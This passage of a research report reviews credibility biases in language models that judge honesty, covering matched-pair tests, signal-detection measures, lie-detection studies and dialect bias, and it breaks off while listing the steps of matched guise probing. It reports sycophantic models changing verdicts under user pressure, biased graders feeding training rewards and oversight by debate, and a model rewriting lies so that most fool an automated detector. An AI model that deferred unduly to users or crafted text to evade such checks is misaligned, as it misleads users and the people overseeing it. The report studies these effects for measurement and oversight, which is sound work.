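# Credibility biases in language models that judge honesty and truth

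## What a credibility bias is and how it is measured

A credibility bias is a shift in how believable a judge finds a statement, caused by a feature that does not bear on whether the statement is true. A juror who trusts a witness less because of an accent has this bias, as does a teacher who marks down a right answer because the pupil sounded unsure. Psychologists have studied such human judges for decades. In the 2020s people began to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make the same kinds of judgments. A model judge is a language model asked to decide whether a statement, an answer or a speaker is truthful or correct. This report says that a model judge "believes" a statement when it outputs "truthful" or "correct", without implying anything about an inner state.

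### What model judges do

Language models are used to judge both whether people are honest and whether claims are true. A travel site might have a model decide whether the writer of a hotel review ever stayed at the hotel, or a reader might paste a post about a vaccine into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) write in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* that models are widely used for fact-checking and content moderation, though researchers still poorly understand them as judges of truth.

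Model judges also decide debates. Two models argue for opposite answers, for example over whether a long contract permits a refund, and a judge that has not studied the contract picks the winner. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists debate alongside "rater assistants", models that help a person grade a stronger model.

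The most common job is probably grading other models. A company can have one model check thousands of answers from its new customer-service model overnight. As Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, developers use such grades to compare systems, to label data, and as feedback or reward in training, so a grader's bias can pass into the model it grades. The people who built these graders expected irrelevant features to cause some trouble. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential grading prompt, written for the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, that instructs the judge to disregard the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

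A model judge can confuse honesty with correctness. A person can sincerely repeat a false rumour, or state a fact while pretending to hold an opinion. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), researchers asked a Mistral model whether writers were being deceptive. Its explanations mostly concerned whether the text was factually accurate and rarely mentioned intent. A judge may therefore score low on a lie-detection test because it assessed accuracy instead of honesty, which is a different fault from credibility bias.

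### Cues, and when it is sensible to use them

A cue is any feature of a message or its source that a judge may use, such as accent, hedging, length or a job title. Cue validity is how well the cue separates true statements from false ones. Suppose 80% of a model's plain answers are right, but only 60% of the answers it opens with "I'm not sure, but". A judge who can't check the answers is right to trust the hedged ones less. If the judge has an answer key, the hedge adds no information, and a judge who still marks hedged answers down is biased. The validity of the same cue therefore depends on what other information the judge has.

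*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people's accuracy at detecting lies is low mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike, and that people rarely rely on the wrong cues.

Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that when the cues in a particular statement are weak, a sensible judge falls back on general knowledge of the situation. In daily life, most people tell the truth most of the time, so a lean toward belief is an informed guess. This holds only if the individual cues really are weak and most speakers in that setting really are honest. Among people with reason to lie, the same reasoning favours a lean toward disbelief. Street's account is about human judges, so whether a model adapts its lean to the setting in the same way must be measured in each case.

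To establish a bias, a study must therefore show both that a cue moves a model's verdicts and that the cue was useless as evidence to that judge in that setting. Dialect is a clear example, since nobody has a good reason to think that a claim about a train timetable is less likely to be true in African American English, a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans. Confidence is much harder to classify. People judge experts by tone, confidence and crispness even in fields other than their own, and AISI treats it as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains. Until someone measures how well confidence predicts accuracy in a given model's answers, a judge that favours confident answers could be either biased or well informed.

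### Sycophancy and plain error

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in very different ways, from agreement with false claims to support for the user's side in a personal quarrel. A verdict is sycophantic when it depends on what the user thinks. A credibility bias can appear without any user opinion, when the judge reads two versions of a stranger's statement and trusts one less than the other.

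A lean toward belief and deference to the user can still act together. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models, all since superseded, judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then contradicted every verdict. Deference alone would change verdicts in both directions, but in all six models the share of reviews judged genuine rose, and most of the lost accuracy was on fake reviews. The models' lean toward belief seems to have made them yield more readily when the user insisted that a review was genuine.

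A credibility bias is also different from inaccuracy. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and systematic error, which pushes them in one direction. A judge that flips a coin has no credibility bias even though it is wrong half the time, while a very accurate judge can have one if its few mistakes fall mostly on speakers of one dialect.

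### Matched pairs and switched verdicts

In a matched-pair test for bias, the experimenter changes one cue in a statement, keeps the content fixed and compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Counting how often a judge rejects hedged answers in ordinary use gives only weak evidence of bias, because hedged answers may well be wrong more often.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether epistemic markers, phrases that state certainty or doubt, change a judge's verdict. The benchmark starts from 2,000 model answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o inserted either a "strengthener" such as "I am confident that" or a "weakener" such as "I'm not sure" into these answers, and human annotators checked the results. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the altered answer.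 Because the judge had the reference answer, it had almost no legitimate use for the marker, so a changed verdict counts as a bias.

Keeping the content fixed is difficult, because a model that rewrites an answer to add jargon may also correct its grammar or drop a detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewriting the answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The judge compares the two rewritten versions, so that other changes the rewriting model tends to make appear in both.

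The simplest result of a matched-pair test is the verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter adds the cue and keeps the content the same. It counts both right verdicts that turn wrong and wrong verdicts that turn right.

> verdict switch rate = (right to wrong) + (wrong to right)
>
> change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

The share of verdicts that switch doesn't show the direction of the shift, and the net change in accuracy can also mislead. For example, when the researchers behind EMBER added weakeners (hedging phrases) to GPT-4's correct answers, the now dated Llama-3-70B switched 4.2% of its verdicts and its accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points. When they added weakeners to GPT-4's incorrect answers, it switched 13.5% of its verdicts and its accuracy rose by 8.3 points. The judge had become more likely to reject any hedged answer,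 which raised its accuracy on incorrect answers without making it better at recognizing errors. Studies therefore need to report results for true and false statements separately.

Some verdicts also change without any cue. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, address this problem for flip rates, the equivalent measure in sycophancy research. They replayed each exchange with the user's objection deleted and everything else identical, then subtracted the changes that still occurred. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on one arithmetic task, these changes reached 26%. The verdict switch rate needs the same control, which means running the unaltered statement twice and measuring how often the judge's verdict differs. Huang and Zhang also found that a mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on items where a model's own answers varied than on items it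 always answered the same way. If cues work the same way, a test built from easy facts will make almost any judge look unbiased.

### Truth bias, discriminability and criterion

Truth bias is the share of all statements that a judge calls truthful. A judge leans toward belief only when this share exceeds the share of statements that are true. Jittham used 100 genuine and 100 fabricated reviews, so a truth bias of 50% was neutral; in a set with 90 true statements out of 100, the neutral figure would be 90%. People lean slightly toward belief. The rates in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a synthesis of studies with 24,483 human judges, work out to a truth bias of about 57% for a balanced set.

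Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability from its tendency to favor one answer, which accuracy and truth bias together do not. Psychologists first applied the theory to the perception of faint stimuli. It assumes that every statement gives the judge some impression of truthfulness. The impressions from true and false statements form two overlapping bell curves, with true statements giving a stronger impression on average. The judge answers "truthful" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is how far the threshold is from the neutral point midway between the peaks.

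Let H be the share of true statements that the judge calls truthful, and F the share of false statements that it calls truthful. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28, and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell true from false. If c is negative, the judge leans toward "truthful", and if it is positive, toward "deceptive".

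Take two invented judges, each with 100 true and 100 false statements to assess.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements called truthful | 90 | 60 |
| False statements called truthful | 70 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Truth bias | 80% | 50% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.90 | 0.00 |

Judge A gets 90 true and 30 false statements right, and judge B gets 60 of each right, so both score 120 out of 200. A is better at telling true statements from false ones, but it loses that advantage by calling 160 of the 200 statements true. If A's threshold moved to the neutral point while its d′ stayed at 0.76, its accuracy would rise from 60% to about 65%. B's threshold is already neutral, so moving it would not improve B's accuracy.

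Which judge is better depends on how many of the statements it will judge are true. When nine in ten are true, A is right 84% of the time and B 60%. When nine in ten are false, A's accuracy drops to 36% and B's stays at 60%. These figures illustrate Street's argument about honest and dishonest settings.

Jittham's tests include a real pair of such judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their accuracy was similar, at 60.5% and 62.0%, but Claude distrusted most reviewers, with a truth bias of 30.5%, while DeepSeek trusted most of them, with a truth bias of 68.0%. The formulas give them a similar d′, 0.61 and 0.69, but opposite criteria, 0.53 and −0.50, reflecting a difference in bias that isn't visible from accuracy alone.

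In a matched-pair test, the experimenter computes H and F once for the plain statements and once for the same statements with the cue. If the cue makes the judge more suspicious of true and false statements alike, c rises and d′ stays roughly the same. If the cue makes the judge worse at telling true statements from false ones, d′ falls. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five models that audited restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied only the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its work. The auditors caught at least 99% of the planted errors whatever the account. But the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. The share barely changed for two Claude Opus models. Chen and colleagues count "reject"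 as the positive answer, so in their work a negative c means a lean toward rejection, the reverse of the convention above. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which sign convention each one uses.

A model's criterion also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to spot AI-written texts and varied the share of such texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. Across 72 comparisons, c moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. Reordering the answer options alone moved c by 0.78. Much of a model's lean in one study may therefore come from the wording of the question, so the fair comparison is between two versions of a statement under the same prompt.

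The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that when this assumption fails, d′ varies with the judge's lean even if the overlap stays the same. The formulas also give no finite value when a judge calls every true statement truthful, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of "truthful" verdicts and 1 to each total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

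### Where the biases might come from

Researchers have three plausible explanations for why a model would acquire credibility biases. All three are hypotheses, and more than one may hold.

A model might pick up these biases from human text, because it learns to predict what people write, and people write down their prejudices about who sounds trustworthy. The support for this is an analogy with factual errors. The early benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions, and the best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The model's false answers often repeated popular misconceptions, so models evidently pick up factual errors from human text. The benchmark did not test whether they also pick up attitudes toward speakers.

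Human preference ratings are another possible source of the bias, with more direct evidence. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict the choice, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters and a reward model both disfavoured answers that expressed doubt. Models trained this way expressed certainty more often than doubt, while models without this training did the opposite. The penalty on doubt was still present in *One Bias After Another* (2026), where the accuracy of reward models fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge.

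Ratings cannot fully explain the bias, however. EMBER's human judges, who were asked which answers were correct, ignored the markers. Perhaps people dislike hedging when asked which answer they prefer but ignore it when asked which is right, and models apply the preference to both tasks. Training may also exaggerate preferences found in the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data for several reward models and found that when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On matched pairs testing five features, including lists, jargon and length, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36).

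The remaining hypothesis is that the bias comes from uneven coverage of language varieties. If training text contains far more standard edited English than African American English or second-language writing, a model will predict the rarer varieties less accurately, and it might treat unexpected wording as a sign of an unreliable source. This is conjecture, but it implies that adding ordinary text in a rarer variety should shrink the bias. If the model instead learned prejudice from what other people write about that variety's speakers, the bias should remain.

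## Lie-detection tests on statements by people

In a lie-detection test, researchers collect honest and deceptive statements from people and ask a judge to tell them apart. Human judges' results are the benchmark for the models.

### The human benchmark

People are poor lie detectors. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, the synthesis that is the source of the human truth bias of about 57%, found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing gives 50%. People recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, according to the summary in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.20, which means the average person barely separates lies from truths, and a c of about −0.18, which is a slight bias toward believing statements.

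*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports a large replication in which generally trusting people had a stronger truth bias (a tendency to believe statements) than others but were no better or worse at detecting lies.

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed, offers an explanation. It holds that people normally believe statements without considering whether they are true, and start to doubt only when something prompts them to. If a colleague says she was ill on Friday, most people give it no thought until someone mentions seeing her at the beach. As *The Brunswik Lens Model* describes the theory, a trigger, such as a suspicious detail, has to be strong enough to make the listener scrutinise the message. If the listener then finds enough evidence, they conclude that the speaker is lying. Otherwise, they go back to believing.

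*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) also sets out the theory's predictions about accuracy. People in the default state are right about honest messages and wrong about lies. When a researcher asks them to look for lies and they have only the speaker's manner to go on, their accuracy depends on whether the speakers in the sample seem as honest as they are. Careful thought helps only when the content of the message offers real clues.

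Almost every test of a model includes an explicit question about whether a statement is a lie. Because that question raises the possibility of lying, the results show the model's bias when prompted to judge honesty, not whether it believes statements by default. Under Levine's theory, the bias should persist until something triggers suspicion, whereas under Street's account it should vary with the setting.

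### Early chatbots

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, made the first comparison between people and language models, using nearly 1,000 judgments. People were right 50–53% of the time and had a truth bias of 59–64%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, had a truth bias of 67–99%. All three have long since been superseded.

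The range is wide because the prompt strongly affected the models' answers. In the figures that Barkett and colleagues reprint, chatbots given a neutral prompt called 99% of statements truthful and caught about 1% of the lies. When the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive, they still caught fewer than 5%. When it said that half of the statements were lies, they caught 45%, and their accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. So these early models had some ability to tell lies from truths, but their bias toward believing statements had almost completely hidden it.

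Markowitz and Hancock also gave GPT-4 statements without asking about honesty, and its responses showed no suspicion of deception. This is the closest parallel to the human default, but it is weak evidence that the model has one, because a chatbot that discusses a hotel review without questioning it may just be doing what the user asked.

### Eight models and three prompts

In 2025 Barkett and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer models. They drew 200 hotel reviews from a published collection, half genuine and half invented, with each half split evenly between favourable and unfavourable. Every model judged every review under three prompts, for 4,800 judgments in total. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The veracity prompt began by stating that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and the base-rate prompt stated that half of the reviews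 were deceptive.

Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same company. Their truth biases were as follows, where 50% is neutral.

| Model | Type | Neutral prompt | Veracity prompt | Base-rate prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
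| o3 | reasoning | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ordinary | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | ordinary | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The reasoning models averaged 59.3% and the ordinary ones 71.0%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the intermediate steps interrupt a tendency to answer "truthful" by default, much as reflection might in a person. OpenAI's reasoning model was 36 points less likely to answer "truthful" than its ordinary counterpart, and Anthropic's was 22 points less likely, but DeepSeek's was 23 points more likely. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, caught only 7% of lies under the neutral prompt, about as bad as the much older GPT-3.5. With only three pairs, one of which showed the opposite effect, the average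 is weak evidence about reasoning itself, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

They also conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but this depends on which people the models are compared with. The models' average of 59.3% is slightly above the 57% in the large synthesis, but at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock measured. R1 also raises that average substantially, since o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both averaged below 57%.

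The difference between individual models is better established. Under the veracity prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a truth bias of 29.0% and R1 had one of 69.0%. Jittham later found values within two percentage points of these for the same models.

Barkett and colleagues published the shares of truths and lies that Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3 correctly identified, which are enough to calculate d′ and c with the formulas given earlier. For Haiku under the neutral prompt, H is 0.92, and F is 0.67 because it caught 33% of the lies and believed the rest. For o3 under the veracity prompt, H is 0.74 and F is 0.25.

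| Model and prompt | Truths caught | Lies caught | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, veracity | 74% | 43% | 58.5% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, base-rate | 61% | 50% | 55.5% | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| o3, neutral | 75% | 59% | 67.0% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| o3, veracity | 74% | 75% | 74.5% | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| o3, base-rate | 74% | 60% | 67.0% | 0.90 | −0.20 |

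o3's best accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than Haiku's. About half of that gap comes from Haiku's bias toward one answer. With the same d′ (ability to tell truths from lies) and a neutral threshold, Haiku would have been right about 68.5% of the time.

Haiku didn't get that benefit when the prompts led it to judge more reviews deceptive. Its criterion moved toward neutral, but its d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.28, and it became less biased and less accurate. A warning about deception can evidently lead a model to judge more statements deceptive without helping it identify the right ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy also fell, from 69.5% under the neutral prompt to 59.5% under the veracity prompt, while o3's rose. With 200 reviews, each of these d′ values is uncertain by about 0.4 either way, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but Haiku's fall is probably too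 large for that.

GPT-4.1, by contrast, recognised 98% of truths but only 16% of lies, averaged over the three prompts, for an accuracy of 57%. Yet those rates give a d′ of about 1.07, close to o3's 1.03 averaged the same way. If the figure is right, GPT-4.1 could distinguish the reviews about as well as o3 and did worse only because it labelled nearly every review truthful. The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the 2% of truths that GPT-4.1 got wrong.

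GPT-4.1 was more accurate on true statements than on lies, and a tendency to believe statements is enough to explain this gap. Barkett and colleagues call the gap sycophantic, but the user in these tests expressed no opinion for the model to agree with.

### A model that leaned toward disbelief

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found the opposite bias. In 12 studies, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that has since been superseded, judge people in video or audio-only recordings. They varied what the people talked about, how long they spoke, how many of them were lying, and the persona they told the model to adopt.

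The model did best when people described their feelings about friends. It was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the speakers truthful, much as a somewhat credulous person would. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. These rates give a d′ of 0.21, about the same as the human average, and a c of 0.97, which is as strong a lean toward disbelief as Haiku's lean toward belief.

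The worst result came from interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy. When Markowitz and Levine kept the naturally low proportion of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. The bias toward disbelief accounts for much of this. At the rates Higley reports, a judge would be right only 26% of the time if nine in ten interviewees told the truth.

Gemini's bias changed with the setting, which fits Street's account better than it fits the idea of a fixed default of belief, but it changed in the wrong direction. The model may have treated the questions themselves as evidence of guilt, since an interviewer who asks about cheating can seem to have grounds for suspicion.

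### What moves the lean

The tests on hotel reviews and cheating interviews differ in material, medium, prompt, proportion of lies and model, and a later experiment helps to separate the effects of these differences. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether models detect lies better when they can consult scientific literature. Markowitz and Levine chose seven theories of deception and collected 50 key works on them, written by the theories' developers where possible. A search program found the six passages most relevant to each statement and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. For comparison, the same models judged the same statements with only a short description of each theory. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, made 39,200 judgments of 700 written or transcribed statements. Levine's theory was one of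 the seven, but he took no part in building the system or analysing the results.

Retrieval made almost no difference. Accuracy was 54.5% with the retrieved passages and 54.6% without them, and truth bias was 57.0% with them and 59.7% without.

Changing only the statements being judged can reverse the direction of the bias. One of the seven descriptions covered the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars give themselves away through involuntary signs of emotion. With that description and no retrieved passages, the four models called 83% of hotel reviews truthful, although half were fake. With the same description, they called only 25% of one set of cheating denials truthful, although 84% were true. Whether models get transcripts or recordings seems to matter much less. Given only transcripts of the cheating interviews, the models still leaned toward disbelief, as Gemini had with recordings.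 Opinions about friends tend to produce a truth bias in either format.

The prompt can matter just as much. Truth bias ranged from 32%, when the prompt described the verifiability approach, to 88%, when it described truth-default theory. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that someone could check and liars avoid them, so a model following it has a reason to reject any vague statement. The one-sentence warning about deception lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's truth bias from 66.5% to 29.0%. Personas matter less. In the 2025 studies, telling Gemini to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or truth bias.

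Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives a model a rule for judging statements when it has no good evidence, but doesn't help it find evidence. The first half is convincing. The second half rests on accuracy, which varied by only eight points between theories. Accuracy is misleading here because 59.4% of the 700 statements were true, so a judge that called every statement truthful would have beaten the 57.9% the models achieved with truth-default theory. Their d′ was only 0.07 with that theory, compared with 0.51 with the verifiability approach and 0.50 with a related theory that has the model look for details and complications. These figures are rough and pool very different materials, but they suggest that telling a model to look for checkable detail helps somewhat.

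Because of the uneven split, the overall truth bias of 58.3% also has to be compared with the share of statements that were true. The two are nearly equal, so the models had no lean toward belief on the whole set, but they believed hotel reviews too often and cheating denials too rarely.

A base rate can mean either the proportion of lies stated in the prompt or the actual proportion in the test. Telling a model that half of the statements are lies usually reduces the share it judges truthful, but the size of the drop varies widely. Haiku's share fell from 79.5% to 55.5%, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 94.5% to 85.0%. The actual proportion can't affect the bias of a judge that sees one statement at a time and has no other information, but it determines how that bias affects accuracy. In the 2026 experiment, accuracy with the truth-default description was 74% on the mostly honest cheating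 transcripts and 52% on the evenly split hotel reviews.

Models also differ from one another on the same task. With identical reviews and the veracity prompt, GPT-4.1 classified 93% of the reviews as truthful, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 29%. No single figure can therefore describe how truth-biased language models are in general, and a developer who wants to know how a particular model is biased has to test it with the prompt and the kind of statement it will be used on.

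### Whether text contains usable cues

If honest and deceptive texts don't differ, a judge can't tell them apart, and its verdicts will reflect only its bias toward calling texts honest or deceptive and its reactions to irrelevant features. The cross-linguistic study *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* suggests this may be true of at least some kinds of writing.

Researchers asked people to write persuasive arguments in German or English, for example that camels store water in their humps. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. Arguing for something can change a person's mind, so in later versions the researchers recorded beliefs both before and after the writing. They then looked for signs of lying reported in earlier work, such as fewer details, more hedging and fewer uses of "I". None correlated significantly with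 deception in these arguments. In other collections of lies, some signs correlated weakly with deception, but those that did in one collection often didn't in another.

The models did about as well as guessing. The best prompts mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.57, while random answers would score about 0.50. One prompt scored 0.73, largely because the model called everything deceptive.

These tests also suggest that reasoning may not cure truth bias. With a simple prompt, the models called most of the arguments honest. Telling the smaller models to reason step by step made them call more arguments deceptive but didn't consistently improve their overall performance. The larger models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, showed truth bias under every type of prompt.

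Other evidence is more favourable to lie detection from text. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled the results of 3,653 automated classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, far above that of unaided people. Researchers had trained most of these systems on labelled truths and lies. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted rather than trained this way, did 1.2 points worse than simple statistical models. That comparison is dated because the literature search ended in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports behind it tested large language models.

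Some of the 74.4% probably comes from flaws in the data. A quarter of the reports in the meta-analysis used the same family of datasets as the hotel reviews that Barkett and colleagues used. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the fake ones. A classifier can score well by recognising which group wrote a review, without learning anything about lying. This may also explain the d′ values near 1 for Haiku, o3 and GPT-4.1. The models in the 2026 experiment stayed close to chance, whichever theory they had, on opinions about friends, where the same sort of people supplied both the truths and the lies.

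Still, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was only 4.7 points lower when researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, though in some studies it fell to chance. At least some of the cues therefore probably hold across datasets. Persuasive arguments may be especially hard to classify, as the cross-linguistic researchers suggest, because people defending a claim polish the text in the same way whether or not they believe it.

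When a small Mistral model mistook lies for truths, it often cited a sincere tone, expressions of emotion or a coherent story. These may not be the real reasons for its verdicts, but a liar can easily supply all three. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's rewrites made 90.6% of lies read as true to an automated lie detector, but only 4.2% of truths read as lies. People's rewrites succeeded about half of the time in each direction.

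### Limits of the evidence

Most of the lies in this research were written at researchers' request. A student who invents a hotel stay for a small payment has little to lose, unlike a suspect or a fraudster, and may write differently. Loconte and colleagues found that 64% of reports dealt with outright fabrication, although many real lies add a false detail to a true account or leave something out. About 82% used only English. Only 12% used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video the researchers had also seen. In the other reports, the label "truthful" often means that a participant was told to be truthful, or that a review came from a real website.

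The hotel reviews have been online since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training, perhaps with their labels. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and think the effect is negligible, but they didn't test it. If a model had memorized the labels, it would seem better at telling truthful reviews from deceptive ones than it is.

The models are also old. By late 2026, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were well behind the strongest systems, and most of the others were out of date. Truth bias has differed so much between models from the same company that one version's figure is a poor guide to the next version's.

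Equal numbers of truths and lies are useful for measuring d′ and c. But few of these tests used a proportion of lies taken from a real setting, so most of them can't show how many errors a deployed model makes.

These tests also don't isolate individual cues. The reviews differ in content, tone, length and writer, so a truth bias of 70% doesn't show what the model was responding to. A model with a neutral criterion overall could still be biased against speakers of one dialect.

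## Matched-pair tests of dialect, accent and second-language writing

Unlike the lie-detection tests, matched-pair tests can show whether a judge reacts to the language variety itself, such as AAE instead of standard American English. Researchers have used them to measure the traits a judge ascribes to a speaker, such as intelligence, and decisions about the speaker, such as whether to hire or convict them. The tests could also measure verdicts on whether the speaker's claims are true. Only a shift in those verdicts is a credibility bias, but almost all research on models has measured traits or decisions. How far these findings apply to credibility depends on whether a judge who thinks less of a speaker also believes the speaker less, and people often do one without the other.

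### Accents and credibility in people

Linguists often use the matched-guise technique, in which someone who speaks two language varieties records the same passage in both. Listeners rate the speaker's traits from the recordings. In some experiments each listener hears both versions, and in others only one. The voice and the content are the same, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the variety.

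In *Dialect on Trial*, King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022) had a Black professor from California record a two-minute account in both African American English (AAE) and standard English. The account described his weekend and was written to resemble an alibi. Each of 116 students heard one version. Those who heard AAE thought the speaker less educated and more likely to be in a gang, but King and colleagues found no difference in how credible or trustworthy he seemed.

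In a later paper with the same main title, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) played listeners a Black man's account of his weekend and told half of them that it was an alibi. Listeners who heard the AAE version rated his character worse and thought him more inclined to crime. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, cite the experiment as showing that he also seemed less trustworthy. The two papers conflict on trustworthiness, though the experiment's 116 students may have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

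Studies with mock jurors have also had mixed results. Kurinec and Weaver (2019) gave jurors a summary of a criminal case and a recording of a witness in one study and the defendant in another. Jurors rated AAE speakers as less professional and less educated. Yet when the evidence favoured the prosecution, they found the defendant less credible if he spoke standard English than if he spoke AAE. This result is fragile, because it was not significant among jurors who correctly identified the defendant's race and dialect. Those jurors were also more likely to convict the AAE speaker than the standard English speaker when the evidence favoured the defence.

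George Zimmerman's trial for killing Trayvon Martin suggests that speaking AAE can make a witness seem less credible. Rachel Jeantel, the leading prosecution witness, testified in AAE, and *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (Rickford and King, 2016) recounts how people dismissed her testimony as incomprehensible and not credible. The case can't show how much of the disbelief was due to dialect, because nobody heard the same testimony in standard English.

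In one experiment, a non-standard accent made speakers more believable. For the master's thesis *Lost in Pronunciation*, Kuyucu (2025) had 137 Turkish adults listen to eight short anecdotes and rate each on a seven-point scale from "definitely a lie" to "definitely true". Two speakers had Italian accents and two Eastern Anatolian. The other four had the standard Istanbul accent, and Kuyucu added noise to two of their recordings to make them harder to follow. Listeners thought the speakers with non-standard accents were less competent but warmer, and rated their anecdotes about 0.4 points closer to "definitely true".

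*Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), a conference poster that seems to describe the same experiment, attributes this advantage to warmth. The figures in the thesis only partly support that. Greater perceived warmth raised the non-standard speakers' truth ratings by 0.10 points, but lower perceived competence reduced them by the same amount, so most of the advantage must have some other source. The speakers also seem to have told different anecdotes, and some may have been more plausible, although Kuyucu tried to choose ones that were about equally believable. Kuyucu suggests that the direction of the bias depends on whether the setting rewards warmth or competence. If so, an accent could make an expert witness less credible even if it helps someone telling a holiday story.

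### How matched guise probing works

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise technique to language models and called their version matched guise probing. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now obsolete, but most later studies of dialect bias build on the method, which has four steps:

1. Take a tweet in AAE and a version in standard English with the same meaning. One AAE tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner starts "I am so happy".
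2. Put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be".
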